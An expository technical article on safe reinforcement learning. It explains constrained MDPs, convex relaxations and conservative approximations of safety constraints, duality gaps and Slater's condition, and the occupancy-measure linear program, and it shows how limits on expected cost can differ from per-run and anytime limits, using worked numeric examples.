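# What convex relaxations of safety constraints give up

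## Safety-constrained policy problems and what it means to relax one

Safe reinforcement learning trains agents, such as robot arms, programs that recommend drug doses or language models, to do a task well while keeping harm within limits. Before an agent can start learning by trial and error, somebody has to express both goals in numbers. The result is an optimization problem, usually a hard one, because the behaviours that stay within the limits tend to form a nonconvex set. A common approach is to replace the safety requirement with a convex one, solve the new problem to optimality and report the guarantee. That guarantee may be sound, but it applies to the new problem, and how much of it carries over to the original depends on what the replacement changed.

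### Policies, rewards and costs

The standard model describes the world by a state (say, a drone's position and speed). In each state the agent picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. To bring in safety, researchers add a cost, which is a number charged for unsafe behaviour, and a budget $d$, which is the limit on that cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit this framework, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. With one cost, it reads

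$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $c$ the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over all runs the policy could produce, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less.

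Safety requirements can be more general than a limit on an average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as maximizing $J(\pi)$ over the safe set $\Pi_{\text{safe}} = \{\pi : f(\pi) \le 0\}$, where $f$ measures how far a policy exceeds its limit. A policy in the safe set is feasible. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let $f$ be the average of any function of a whole run. This includes crash probabilities, because the probability of a crash is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when a run contains a crash and 0 otherwise.

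### The forms a safety requirement takes

The cost at step $t$ is $c_t$. These are the main forms. The first five are close to those Wachi and colleagues catalogue.

| Requirement | In symbols | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost (expected-cost constraint) | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t] \le d$ | A factory limits the wear on its machines, averaged over production runs |
| Total cost of every run (per-run constraint, checked at the end) | $\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d$ with probability 1 | No patient's total radiation dose may pass a tissue limit |
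| Cost at every moment (per-run constraint, checked throughout) | $c_t \le d$ for all $t$, with probability 1 | A robot arm's torque may never exceed what the motor can bear |
| Worst moment, on average | $\max_t (\mathbb{E}[c_t] - d_t) \le 0$ | The expected load on a power line, at its worst hour, stays under that hour's rating |
| Probability of any violation (chance constraint) | $\mathbb{P}(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe}) \le \delta$ | A drone collides with an obstacle in at most 1% of flights |
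| Average over the worst runs (conditional value at risk, CVaR) | mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs $\le d$ | A fund limits its average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes |

The choice between these constraints matters, even though their notation is similar. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a limit on every run's total is stricter than the same limit on the average, and gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples of areas where people insist on a limit at every step. Mestres and colleagues likewise call chance constraints "not equivalent" to limits on expected total cost. Most of the literature nevertheless uses the average. Kushwaha and colleagues assume it through most of their survey, on the grounds that it covers many practical cases and has well-developed theory.

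The worst-moment form is easy to misread because its maximum is taken over the expected cost at each step, which is an average across runs. Suppose every run of a hundred steps contains exactly one harmful step, of cost 1, at a random time. The expected cost at any given step is then 0.01, well within a limit of 0.05, even though every run exceeds that limit at its harmful step.

### Convexity, and a region with a hole in it

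A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A function is convex if its graph is bowl-shaped, meaning that the straight line between any two points on the graph never dips below it. Minimizing a convex function over a convex set is a convex problem, and so is maximizing a function whose graph is an upside-down bowl.

The attraction of such problems is that a local optimum, a point no worse than any feasible point near it, is automatically a global one. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, prove this by contradiction. Let $x$ be a local optimum for minimizing $f$, and suppose that some feasible point $y$, possibly far away, has $f(y) < f(x)$. Take a short step from $x$ towards $y$, to $z = (1-\theta)x + \theta y$ with $\theta$ small. The point $z$ is feasible because the set is convex. And because the function is convex,

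$$f(z) \le (1-\theta) f(x) + \theta f(y) < f(x).$$

So there are better feasible points arbitrarily close to $x$, which contradicts the assumption that $x$ is locally optimal. An algorithm that searches only near its current point therefore cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one.

The proof requires $z$ to be feasible, which can fail if the feasible set has a hole. For example, suppose a drone must stay outside a disc of radius one metre around a mast. The points one metre east and one metre west of the mast are both allowed, but their midpoint is the mast itself, which is not. The drone can fly past the mast on the left or on the right, and no series of small safe changes turns one route into the other. A planner that starts on the longer side may well finish with the best route on that side, but not the best route overall.

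The set of safe policies can be nonconvex even when there is no obstacle to avoid. Suppose a task has two decisions, and the agent crashes only if it takes the risky action at the first and, having done so, takes it again at the second. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the risky action at each decision, the crash probability is $pq$. Let the budget be 0.1. The policies $(p,q) = (1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ never crash, but averaging them state by state gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, which crashes with probability 0.25. The safe set becomes convex if we describe each policy by its occupancy measure (how often, discounted and on average, it visits each state and takes each action there), because a limit on expected cost is linear in that measure.

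### Three ways to replace a constraint

If the drone's goal is to hover as close as possible to a point half a metre east of the mast, the best allowed position is one metre east of the mast, half a metre from the target.

An outer relaxation replaces the safe set with a larger set that contains it. Optimization textbooks use "relaxation" in this sense, though writers on safety often use it for any simplifying replacement. Since the larger set includes every safe choice, the relaxed optimum is at least as good as the true one, and its value bounds what any safe solution can achieve. The typical error of an outer relaxation is to return an unsafe solution. In the drone example, the smallest convex set containing everything outside the disc is the whole plane, so the relaxation removes the constraint and places the drone at its target, inside the forbidden disc. If the relaxed optimum satisfies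 the original constraint, it also solves the original problem, and the relaxation is exact.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses an outer relaxation that replaces the probability that a whole run stays safe with the per-step probability of being safe, averaged over the run. A high average is necessary for safety but, as the paper acknowledges, not sufficient.

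Wachi and colleagues define a conservative approximation as one whose constraint admits only policies that the original constraint also admits, which is the opposite of a relaxation. Its solutions are therefore safe, but they may earn less reward, or there may be no solution at all. Suppose the drone's designers allow only positions at least one metre west of the mast. That region is convex and entirely safe, but its best position is 1.5 metres from the target, compared with 0.5 metres under the original constraint. If there is a wall 0.8 metres west of the mast and the drone is on the mast's side of it, the approximate problem has no solution, although the drone could still hover safely to the east. The designers would have lost nothing by allowing only positions at least one metre east of the mast instead. The two regions are equally safe and equally simple, and the approximate problem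 contains no information about which is better.

Linearization replaces the constraint function with its tangent at the current point. It can make any of these errors, depending on how the function curves. Linearizing the keep-out disc at the point one metre west of the mast gives exactly the west-side rule, which is safe but also excludes safe positions. Linearizing a keep-in rule at the same point, for a drone that must stay within a metre of the mast, gives a straight boundary that admits points outside the circle.

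### Prices and the duality gap

Another approach is to stop forbidding unsafe behaviour and charge for it. The Lagrangian subtracts from the reward a price times the excess cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the multiplier, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as the "price" of violating the constraint. For a fixed price the problem has no constraint left, only an adjusted reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the best value of $L$ over all policies. A feasible policy has $C(\pi) \le d$, so the subtracted term is zero or negative, and

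$$J(\pi) \le L(\pi,\lambda) \le g(\lambda) \quad \text{for every feasible } \pi.$$

This is weak duality: any price at all gives a ceiling on what a safe policy can earn. Boyd and Vandenberghe stress that it holds for nonconvex problems too. The lowest such ceiling minus the best reward $J^\star$ that a feasible policy attains is the duality gap,

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} g(\lambda) - J^\star \ge 0,$$

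and strong duality means that the gap is zero.

A delivery robot with two policies illustrates the gap. The careful policy has reward 4 and cost 0, the fast one has reward 10 and cost 2, and the budget is 1. If the robot must pick one policy and stick to it, only the careful one is feasible, so $J^\star = 4$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ on the cost constraint, the fast policy is worth $10 - \lambda$ and the careful one $4 + \lambda$. The larger of these values is smallest at $\lambda = 3$, where both equal 7, so the relaxation gives a bound of 7 and the gap is 3. If the robot can instead choose its policy by a fair coin toss each morning, its average cost is 1 and its average reward is 7, which closes the gap. However, on about half of all mornings it incurs a cost of 2, twice the budget.

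With the coin allowed, the optimal multiplier also measures how much reward a larger budget adds. Raising the budget from 1 to 1.1 lets the robot go fast on 55% of mornings and raises its average reward from 7 to 7.3, a rate of 3 units of reward per unit of budget. In general, when strong duality holds and the best reward varies smoothly with the budget, the optimal multiplier is the rate at which the best reward rises as the budget increases.

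The usual guarantee of a zero gap is Slater's condition, that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare:

$$C(\bar\pi) < d \quad \text{for some } \bar\pi.$$

It works only in combination with convexity. The robot that cannot toss a coin meets Slater's condition, since the careful policy costs 0 against a budget of 1, and has a gap of 3 all the same. Convexity alone is not enough either. Iancu (2025), in *Convex Duality and Optimality Conditions*, gives a convex problem with a gap of 1: minimize $e^{-x}$ subject to $x^2/y \le 0$, with $y \ge 1$. The constraint forces $x = 0$, for a value of 1. But whatever the price, one can take $x$ large and $y$ far larger still, so that both $e^{-x}$ and the charge for the violation shrink towards zero, and no price can certify anything better than 0. The quantity $x^2/y$ is never negative, so there is no room to spare. A safety rule of zero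 expected harm, with costs that are never negative, fails Slater's condition for just this reason. (If the constraint is linear the condition can be dropped, which rescues a good many CMDPs.)

### What a claim of optimality can mean

When the designers of a method report that it finds an optimal safe policy, there are three things to ask:

1. Is the policy optimal for the relaxed problem?
2. Is it feasible for the original problem?
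3. How far is its reward from the best that the original problem allows?

The drone sitting on its target, half a metre from the mast, is optimal for its problem but unsafe. How far it is from the best safe position hardly matters, because it got its score by breaking the safety rule. The drone behind the west-side line is optimal for its problem and safe, but a metre further from the target than it needed to be. A solver would give both positions the same certificate of global optimality.

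Wachi and colleagues rate optimality and safety separately in their table of published algorithms. For example, they list a chance-constrained planning method that Ono and colleagues published in 2015 as safe both during and after training, but with no guarantee of optimality. The safety column refers to whichever constraint the algorithm's designers chose, so if a method limits expected cost, a mark in that column does not guarantee that any single run stays within the limit.

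How far a safe policy falls short is the hardest of the three to settle, because nobody knows the true optimum, but the shortfall can be bounded. An outer relaxation or a multiplier gives an upper bound on the best safe performance, any feasible policy gives a lower bound, and that policy's shortfall is at most the difference. The difference alone doesn't show whether the policy is poor or the bound is loose. For the drone behind the west-side line, the relaxation gives a distance of 0 metres and the drone achieves 1.5, so it is at most 1.5 metres worse than the best, and in fact it is 1 metre worse. For the robot without a coin, the upper bound is 7 and the careful policy earns 4, which allows a shortfall of up to 3, even though the careful policy is optimal.

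## The linear program over state-action frequencies, and what it preserves exactly

When the safety requirement is a limit on expected total cost, the problem can be made convex by describing each policy with its occupancy measure instead of its action probabilities. The best reward stays the same, and every solution translates back into a policy that meets the original limit.

### Two safe policies with an unsafe midpoint

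The two-decision task from earlier has a budget of 0.1. Each run starts in state 1, where the safe action ends the run and the risky action leads to state 2. In state 2, the safe action ends the run and the risky action causes a crash, which has a cost of 1. The probabilities of taking the risky action in states 1 and 2 are $p_1$ and $p_2$.

The policies $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$ are both safe, with a crash probability of exactly 0.1. Their midpoint $(0.55, 0.55)$ crashes with probability 0.3025. Any convex set that contains all the safe policies also contains this midpoint. The smallest such set consists of the policies with $p_1 + p_2 \le 1.1$, and the midpoint is the most dangerous policy in it. Convexifying the safe set in these coordinates therefore allows crash probabilities up to about three times the limit.

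Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, use essentially the same example to prove that the safe set can be nonconvex. Their agent collects a utility of 1 unless it takes the second of its two actions twice in a row, and its average utility must be at least 0.9. Two policies score about 0.917 each, but the policy halfway between them scores 0.75. That midpoint averages the parameters of a softmax policy (the raw scores that a formula turns into probabilities), so the safe set can be nonconvex in parameters as well as in probabilities. The expected reward is also not concave, so a midpoint's reward can be lower than the average of the two policies' rewards. For another pair of policies in the same task, that average is 5/16 and the midpoint's reward is 4/16.

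### The occupancy measure and its linear program

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ lists, for each state $s$ and action $a$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes $a$ in $s$:

$$x_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Expected totals are weighted sums of these numbers:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x_\pi(s,a), \qquad C(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x_\pi(s,a).$$

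Both are linear in $x$, however tangled their dependence on the policy's probabilities. It remains to say which lists of numbers are the occupancy measure of some policy. They are the nonnegative ones that satisfy a flow constraint at every state:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

The left side counts visits to $s$. The right side counts the ways of getting there: $\mu(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in $s$, and $P(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability that action $a'$ in state $s'$ leads to $s$. The safety problem then becomes a linear program, meaning a linear objective with linear constraints:

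$$\max_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d \ \text{ and the flow constraints.}$$

Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, credit this formulation to Altman's 1999 book. To turn a solution back into a policy, divide the count for each action by the total count for its state:

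$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

In states that the agent never visits, any choice will do.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, sets out the argument that this translation loses nothing. The visit counts of any policy, even one that depends on the whole history of the run, satisfy the flow constraints, because these only keep track of visits. The formula above turns those counts into a policy that depends only on the current state. With the new policy's action probabilities fixed, the flow constraints become one linear equation per state, and with $\gamma < 1$ these equations have exactly one solution. Both policies' counts solve them, so the counts are equal. The same reasoning applies to any $x$ that the linear program returns. Every policy therefore corresponds to a feasible $x$ with the same expected reward and cost, and every feasible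 $x$ to a policy. The linear program describes the same set of safe policies in different coordinates, so it is neither an outer relaxation nor a conservative approximation.

A run of the two-decision task lasts at most two steps, so we can drop the discounting by setting $\gamma = 1$. The counts for the two safe policies are then as follows.

| Policy $(p_1,p_2)$ | State 1, risky | State 1, safe | State 2, risky | State 2, safe |
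|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0.1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $(0.1, 1)$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average of the two rows | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The average satisfies the flow constraints because the state 1 entries sum to 1 and the state 2 entries sum to 0.55, the frequency with which the agent moves on from state 1. The recovery formula gives $p_1 = 0.55$ and $p_2 = 0.1/0.55 \approx 0.18$. The expected harm is exactly 0.1, as it was for both original policies.

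The second probability is 0.18 rather than 0.55 because the first policy always reaches state 2 and the second reaches it only one time in ten. Ten out of every eleven visits to state 2 therefore come from the first policy, which is careful there. Averaging the probabilities directly gives both policies equal weight in state 2, which causes the extra crashes.

Let $u$ be the frequency of the risky action in state 1 and $v$ its frequency in state 2. The possible pairs fill the triangle $0 \le v \le u \le 1$, and the safety limit $v \le 0.1$ cuts it along a straight line. In the original coordinates, the boundary is the curve $p_1p_2 = 0.1$, and the feasible set is not convex. The cut triangle has four corners, each corresponding to a policy. One policy takes the safe action in state 1, another takes the risk in state 1 and never in state 2, and the remaining two have $(p_1, p_2)$ equal to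 $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$. A linear program over such a region always has an optimal solution at a corner, so one of these four policies is optimal for any rewards on the actions.

None of the four randomizes in more than one state. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) gives the general version, which is that with $J$ constraints and under mild conditions, some optimal policy has an occupancy measure that is a mixture of those of at most $J+1$ deterministic policies. For instance, the occupancy measure of the policy $(1, 0.1)$ is 0.9 times that of "risky, then safe" plus 0.1 times that of "risky twice".

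### Why the duality gap is zero

The linear program has one variable for every pair of state and action, which makes it slow or impractical to solve when there are very many states. The dual problem has only one variable per constraint, its multiplier. It is also convex whatever the original problem looks like, because the dual function $g(\lambda)$ is a maximum of functions that are linear in $\lambda$. Solving the dual instead is a large saving if the minimum of $g(\lambda)$ equals the true optimum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that it does for CMDPs that satisfy Slater's condition and have bounded rewards and costs. For finite CMDPs the result is older, and Ding and colleagues trace it to a theorem in Altman's book.

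The proof by Paternain and colleagues works with the perturbation function, which gives the best reward for every possible budget $b$:

$$V(b) = \max_\pi \{\,J(\pi) : C(\pi) \le b\,\}.$$

If no policy meets the budget, $V(b) = -\infty$. At the actual budget, $V(d) = J^\star$.

They first show that $V$ is concave. Take two budgets $b_1$ and $b_2$, with best policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and occupancy measures $x_1$ and $x_2$, and form the mixture $x_\theta = \theta x_1 + (1-\theta)x_2$ for some $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so $x_\theta$ belongs to some policy. Cost is linear in $x$, so that policy costs at most $\theta b_1 + (1-\theta)b_2$. Reward is linear too, so it earns exactly $\theta V(b_1) + (1-\theta)V(b_2)$. The best policy for the intermediate budget can only do better:

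$$V(\theta b_1 + (1-\theta) b_2) \ \ge\ \theta V(b_1) + (1-\theta) V(b_2).$$

The argument depends on the set of occupancy measures being convex. With finitely many states and actions, this follows from the linearity of the flow constraints, since the average of two solutions of a linear equation is also a solution. Paternain and colleagues allow continuous states and actions, where they rely on a 1988 theorem by Vivek Borkar. Continuous problems usually need extra conditions. According to *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), almost all earlier studies of such spaces assumed that the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action.

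Concavity and Slater's condition together close the gap. Paternain and colleagues quote this as a known result, and the reason is geometric. At any point inside the range of workable budgets, a concave function has a supporting line, a straight line that touches its graph there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let $\lambda^\star$ be the slope of this line at $d$. It is not negative, because a larger budget never lowers the best reward. Then for every $b$,

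$$V(b) \le V(d) + \lambda^\star (b - d).$$

Now take any policy $\pi$, safe or not. It meets a budget equal to its own cost, so

$$J(\pi) \ \le\ V(C(\pi)) \ \le\ J^\star + \lambda^\star\,(C(\pi) - d).$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $L(\pi,\lambda^\star) \le J^\star$ for every policy $\pi$, and hence $g(\lambda^\star) \le J^\star$. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so the duality gap is zero.

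The argument fails at the first step for the delivery robot that cannot randomize. With only two policies, its perturbation function is flat at 4 and jumps to 10 when the budget reaches 2. A line through the graph at budget 1 would need a slope of at least 6 to stay on or above the graph at budget 2, but it would then pass below the graph at budget 0.

Slater's condition ensures that the supporting line has a finite slope. If $d$ is the smallest budget that any policy can meet, the graph starts at $d$ and may rise vertically from there. Suppose the agent picks a speed $a$ between 0 and 1, for a reward of $a$ and a cost of $a^2$, with a budget of 0. Then $V(b) = \sqrt{b}$ for budgets up to 1, and its slope is infinite at 0. A multiplier $\lambda$ of at least $1/2$ gives the upper bound $1/(4\lambda)$, which approaches the true optimum of 0 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it, so no multiplier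 is optimal. In Iancu's convex problem with a gap of 1, the best value jumps as soon as the budget rises above 0, and raising the multiplier does not close the gap.

Finite CMDPs avoid both troubles, because their perturbation function consists of straight pieces. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves the finite case by the duality theorem for linear programs, which needs only a feasible problem with a bounded optimum. Slater's condition is still useful there because it limits how high the price can be. If some policy $\bar\pi$ stays below the budget by a margin $\xi$, then $J^\star = g(\lambda^\star) \ge J(\bar\pi) + \lambda^\star \xi$, and therefore

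$$0 \le \lambda^\star \le \frac{J^\star - J(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

Ding and colleagues use this bound to restrict their algorithm's search for the Lagrange multiplier to a finite interval. In practice, designers often know a policy that strictly satisfies the constraint. *LOLLA* (2026) applies the theorem to a radio-link controller with a limit on transmission errors. Slater's condition holds there because the lowest transmission setting stays strictly within the limit.

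Paternain and colleagues also measured the gap in a small grid world where an agent had to cross from left to right over one of two bridges. The shorter route used the unsafe bridge, which the constraint required the agent to avoid with 99% probability. When they solved the penalized problem exactly at each round with a shortest-path algorithm, the gap effectively vanished. When they instead took a single step of policy gradient, a standard learning method, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases.

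### A choice between fast and slow

For example, an agent making a single decision can go fast, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or slow, for a reward and cost of 0. The budget for expected cost is 0.1. If $q$ is the probability of going fast, both the expected reward and the expected cost equal $q$. The best safe policy therefore goes fast with probability 0.1, so $J^\star = 0.1$.

With a price $\lambda$ on excess cost, the Lagrangian is

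$$L(q,\lambda) = q - \lambda\,(q - 0.1) = (1-\lambda)\,q + 0.1\lambda.$$

For prices below 1 the first term is positive and the agent does best with $q = 1$. For prices above 1 it does best with $q = 0$. The ceiling is therefore

$$g(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.9\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 1,\\ 0.1\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \ge 1.\end{cases}$$

It falls from 1 at a price of zero to 0.1 at a price of 1, and then rises again. The optimal multiplier is $\lambda^\star = 1$, the dual value is 0.1, and the gap is zero. (At that price every $q$ scores 0.1, including $q = 1$, so the price alone does not single out a safe policy.)

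The perturbation function gives the same result. For budgets between 0 and 1, the best reward equals the budget, so $V(b) = b$ and the multiplier is the slope, 1. Above a budget of 1, the agent can always go fast, so extra budget adds no reward and the multiplier is 0. Going slow earns 0 and leaves a margin of 0.1, so Slater's condition gives the bound $\lambda^\star \le (0.1 - 0)/0.1 = 1$, which is tight here.

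If the designers reduce the budget to zero, no policy can satisfy the constraint with slack. The upper bound becomes $1-\lambda$ for $\lambda < 1$ and 0 for $\lambda \ge 1$. The duality gap is still zero, but every multiplier $\lambda \ge 1$ is now optimal, so the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded.

### What the result assumes

The reward and the cost must be sums over the steps of a run. *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) states that when the objective and the constraints add up step by step, visit frequencies preserve every quantity that the problem optimizes or limits. The crash probability in the two-decision task qualifies because a crash happens at most once, at an identifiable state and action, so the cost can be assigned there. The sums also need a common discount factor. If each constraint has its own, no single occupancy measure describes them all,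 and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg (2000) that just checking whether such a problem has a feasible policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Ying and colleagues relax additivity, showing that strong duality still holds, again under Slater's condition, when the reward is any concave function of the occupancy measure and the cost is any convex one. This covers, for example, a requirement that the agent's visit frequencies stay within a given distance of those of a policy the designers already trust.

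The limits must also be on expected values. Suppose a run has two rounds, and going fast in a round adds 1 to a total we want to limit. One agent tosses a coin at the start and goes fast in both rounds or in neither, and another tosses a fresh coin each round. Both go fast with probability 1/2 in each round, so their occupancy measures are identical. But the total reaches 2 in half of the first agent's runs and only a quarter of the second's. Since both agents satisfy exactly the same constraints on occupancy measures, no such constraint can limit how often a run's total reaches 2.

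The agent has to be free to randomize, as the example of the delivery robot without a coin showed. Randomization can be hard to accept in practice. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of autonomous driving, where a decision that depends on a die roll is hard to explain or justify. But ruling out randomization also makes the computation harder, and the post shows that checking whether any deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard. In its proof, the states are the points of a network, the actions are its links, and the agent earns 1 each time it leaves a chosen starting point. Two constraints together require its total reward to equal what it would earn by returning every $N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of points. A deterministic policy can meet them only by visiting every point exactly once before returning to the start, and deciding whether a network has such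 a tour is a classic NP-hard problem.

The theorem requires the environment to stay the same whichever policy the agent follows. Designers who do not trust their model of the environment sometimes demand safety under the worst case in a range of models. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, prove with a two-state example that the duality gap can then be positive. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) explains that the set of occupancy measures is no longer convex because different policies have different worst cases. Averaging the frequencies of two policies, each in its own worst case, can give frequencies that no policy produces in its worst case. Writing down the linear program requires the transition probabilities,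 but in a fixed environment the gap is zero whether or not anyone knows them, which is why the theorem is useful for agents that learn by trial and error.

The linear program's guarantee holds only for the mix of starting states that went into it. In an example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, only the first step counts, and the average of a second measure must not be negative. An agent that starts on the left can stay there, which scores 0 on both reward and the second measure, or move right, which scores 1 on reward and −1 on the second measure. An agent that starts on the right scores 1 on both. If 60% of runs start on the left, the best safe policy moves right from there with probability 2/3, and the second measure averages exactly 0. If all runs start on the left, the second measure averages −2/3 under the same policy, which violates the constraint.

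The set of occupancy measures can be nonconvex without discounting, when the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Suppose an agent can stay or move between two rooms at each step. Spending half the time in each room without ever moving satisfies the flow constraints, but a policy that depends only on the current room cannot do this. It can come arbitrarily close by moving very rarely. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove that strong duality still holds in a class of finite problems that includes this one. In that class, the set is missing only some boundary points of the full convex set, and never its corners, so neither the best achievable value nor the ceilings change. They consider it unclear whether strong duality holds when the agent's actions can trap it in one of several separate regions.

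Finally, the proof uses the policy that corresponds to the mixture $x_\theta$, so the policy class must include it. A table with an entry for every state and action can represent this policy, but a neural network of limited size may not be able to, and then the gap can reopen.

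## Replacing a limit on every run by a limit on the average

The linear program handles a limit on expected total cost, but as Wachi and colleagues note, designers often want every run to stay within the budget $d$. Most methods replace this per-run limit with the same limit on the average, because only the average is linear in the occupancy measure. The probability of exceeding the budget is not a function of the occupancy measure, as the two coin-tossing agents of the previous section showed. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* also gives a practical reason. An agent that learns by trial and error can estimate how likely it is to stay safe but has no straightforward way to optimize its policy for that probability, whereas standard algorithms can optimize a cumulative cost.

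### How far apart the two sets are

If every run has a cost of at most $d$, the average cost is also at most $d$. Every policy that meets the per-run limit therefore meets the average limit, so the replacement is an outer relaxation.

A policy that keeps its average cost within a limit $d$ can still exceed $d$ on individual runs. If its cost is $M$ with probability $d/M$ and zero otherwise, its average cost is exactly $d$, however large $M$ is. Small violations can also be very common. If the cost is $1.01d$ in 99% of runs and zero in the rest, the average is $0.9999d$, which is within the limit.

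When costs are never negative, a limit on the average also limits how often large violations happen. At most one run in $k$ can have a cost of at least $k$ times the budget $d$, since otherwise those runs alone would push the average above $d$. For the same reason, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs is at most ten times the overall average. If the budget is zero, the two limits are equivalent, because nonnegative costs average to zero only if every run has zero cost (apart from a set of runs with probability zero).

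The average is also taken over starting states, so it can hide large differences between runs even when nothing in the environment is random. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum in a deterministic simulation where better performance tended to raise the safety cost. Agents trained with two standard methods met the limit on average by favouring performance from some starting positions and safety from others.

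A limit on the total also doesn't restrict when costs occur. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a driving policy can meet an expected budget and still produce short bursts of unsafe actions, any one of which might cause a crash. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) studies repeated choices between options that use up a resource, and requires resource use to stay below a fixed rate at every round. A policy can violate that requirement early on and still finish within its total budget.

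### Anytime constraints

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the requirement that the accumulated cost never exceeds a budget $B$ at any point in any run:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every step } k\Big] = 1.$$

If costs are never negative, this is the same as a limit on the undiscounted total, because the total can't fall once it has passed $B$. The two can differ when some costs are negative. For example, a planned car trip that includes refuelling may stay within its net fuel budget even though the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

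Their main example has two steps. In the first, the agent incurs a cost of $B$ or 0, each with probability 1/2, whatever it does. In the second, it chooses between a risky action, with reward $x$ and cost $B$, and a safe action, with zero reward and zero cost.

| Policy in the second step | Expected reward | Total cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Risky only if the first cost was 0 | $x/2$ | Always $B$ |
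| Risky with probability 1/2 | $x/2$ | 0, $B$ or $2B$, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 |
| Never risky | 0 | 0 or $B$, with probability 1/2 each |

The policy whose second action depends on the first cost is the best one under the anytime constraint. It takes the risky action half the time overall, so it has the same occupancy measure as the coin toss. The linear program's recovery formula returns the coin toss, which has the same expected reward and expected cost. But the agent's next action no longer depends on the cost so far, so one run in four costs twice the budget.

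To make the violation arbitrarily large, McMahan and Zhu change the first cost to $B/(2\delta)$ with probability $\delta$, which leaves its average at $B/2$. The coin toss is still optimal under the expected-cost limit, and a run now costs $B/(2\delta) + B$ with probability $\delta/2$. But for small $\delta$ the first cost, when it occurs, exceeds the budget by itself, so no policy could have met the anytime constraint. The violation can also be arbitrarily large in a simpler case where a safe policy does exist. Suppose the agent chooses once between doing nothing and a risky action that yields a reward of $x$ and, with probability $\delta$, costs $B/\delta$. The expected cost is $B$, so the expected-cost limit allows the risky action every time, and a run can cost $1/\delta$ times the budget. A chance constraint with tolerance $\delta$ allows the risky action however large its cost, because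 it limits how often runs exceed the budget but not by how much.

Giving the solver a smaller budget than the real one can make its policy safe, but the loss in reward can be arbitrarily large. In the two-step example, a policy that ignores the first cost is safe only if it never takes the risky action. An expected-cost limit rules out that action once the budget falls to $B/2$. The policy then earns nothing, while the best safe policy earns $x/2$, and $x$ can be any size. Below $B/2$, no policy meets the expected-cost limit.

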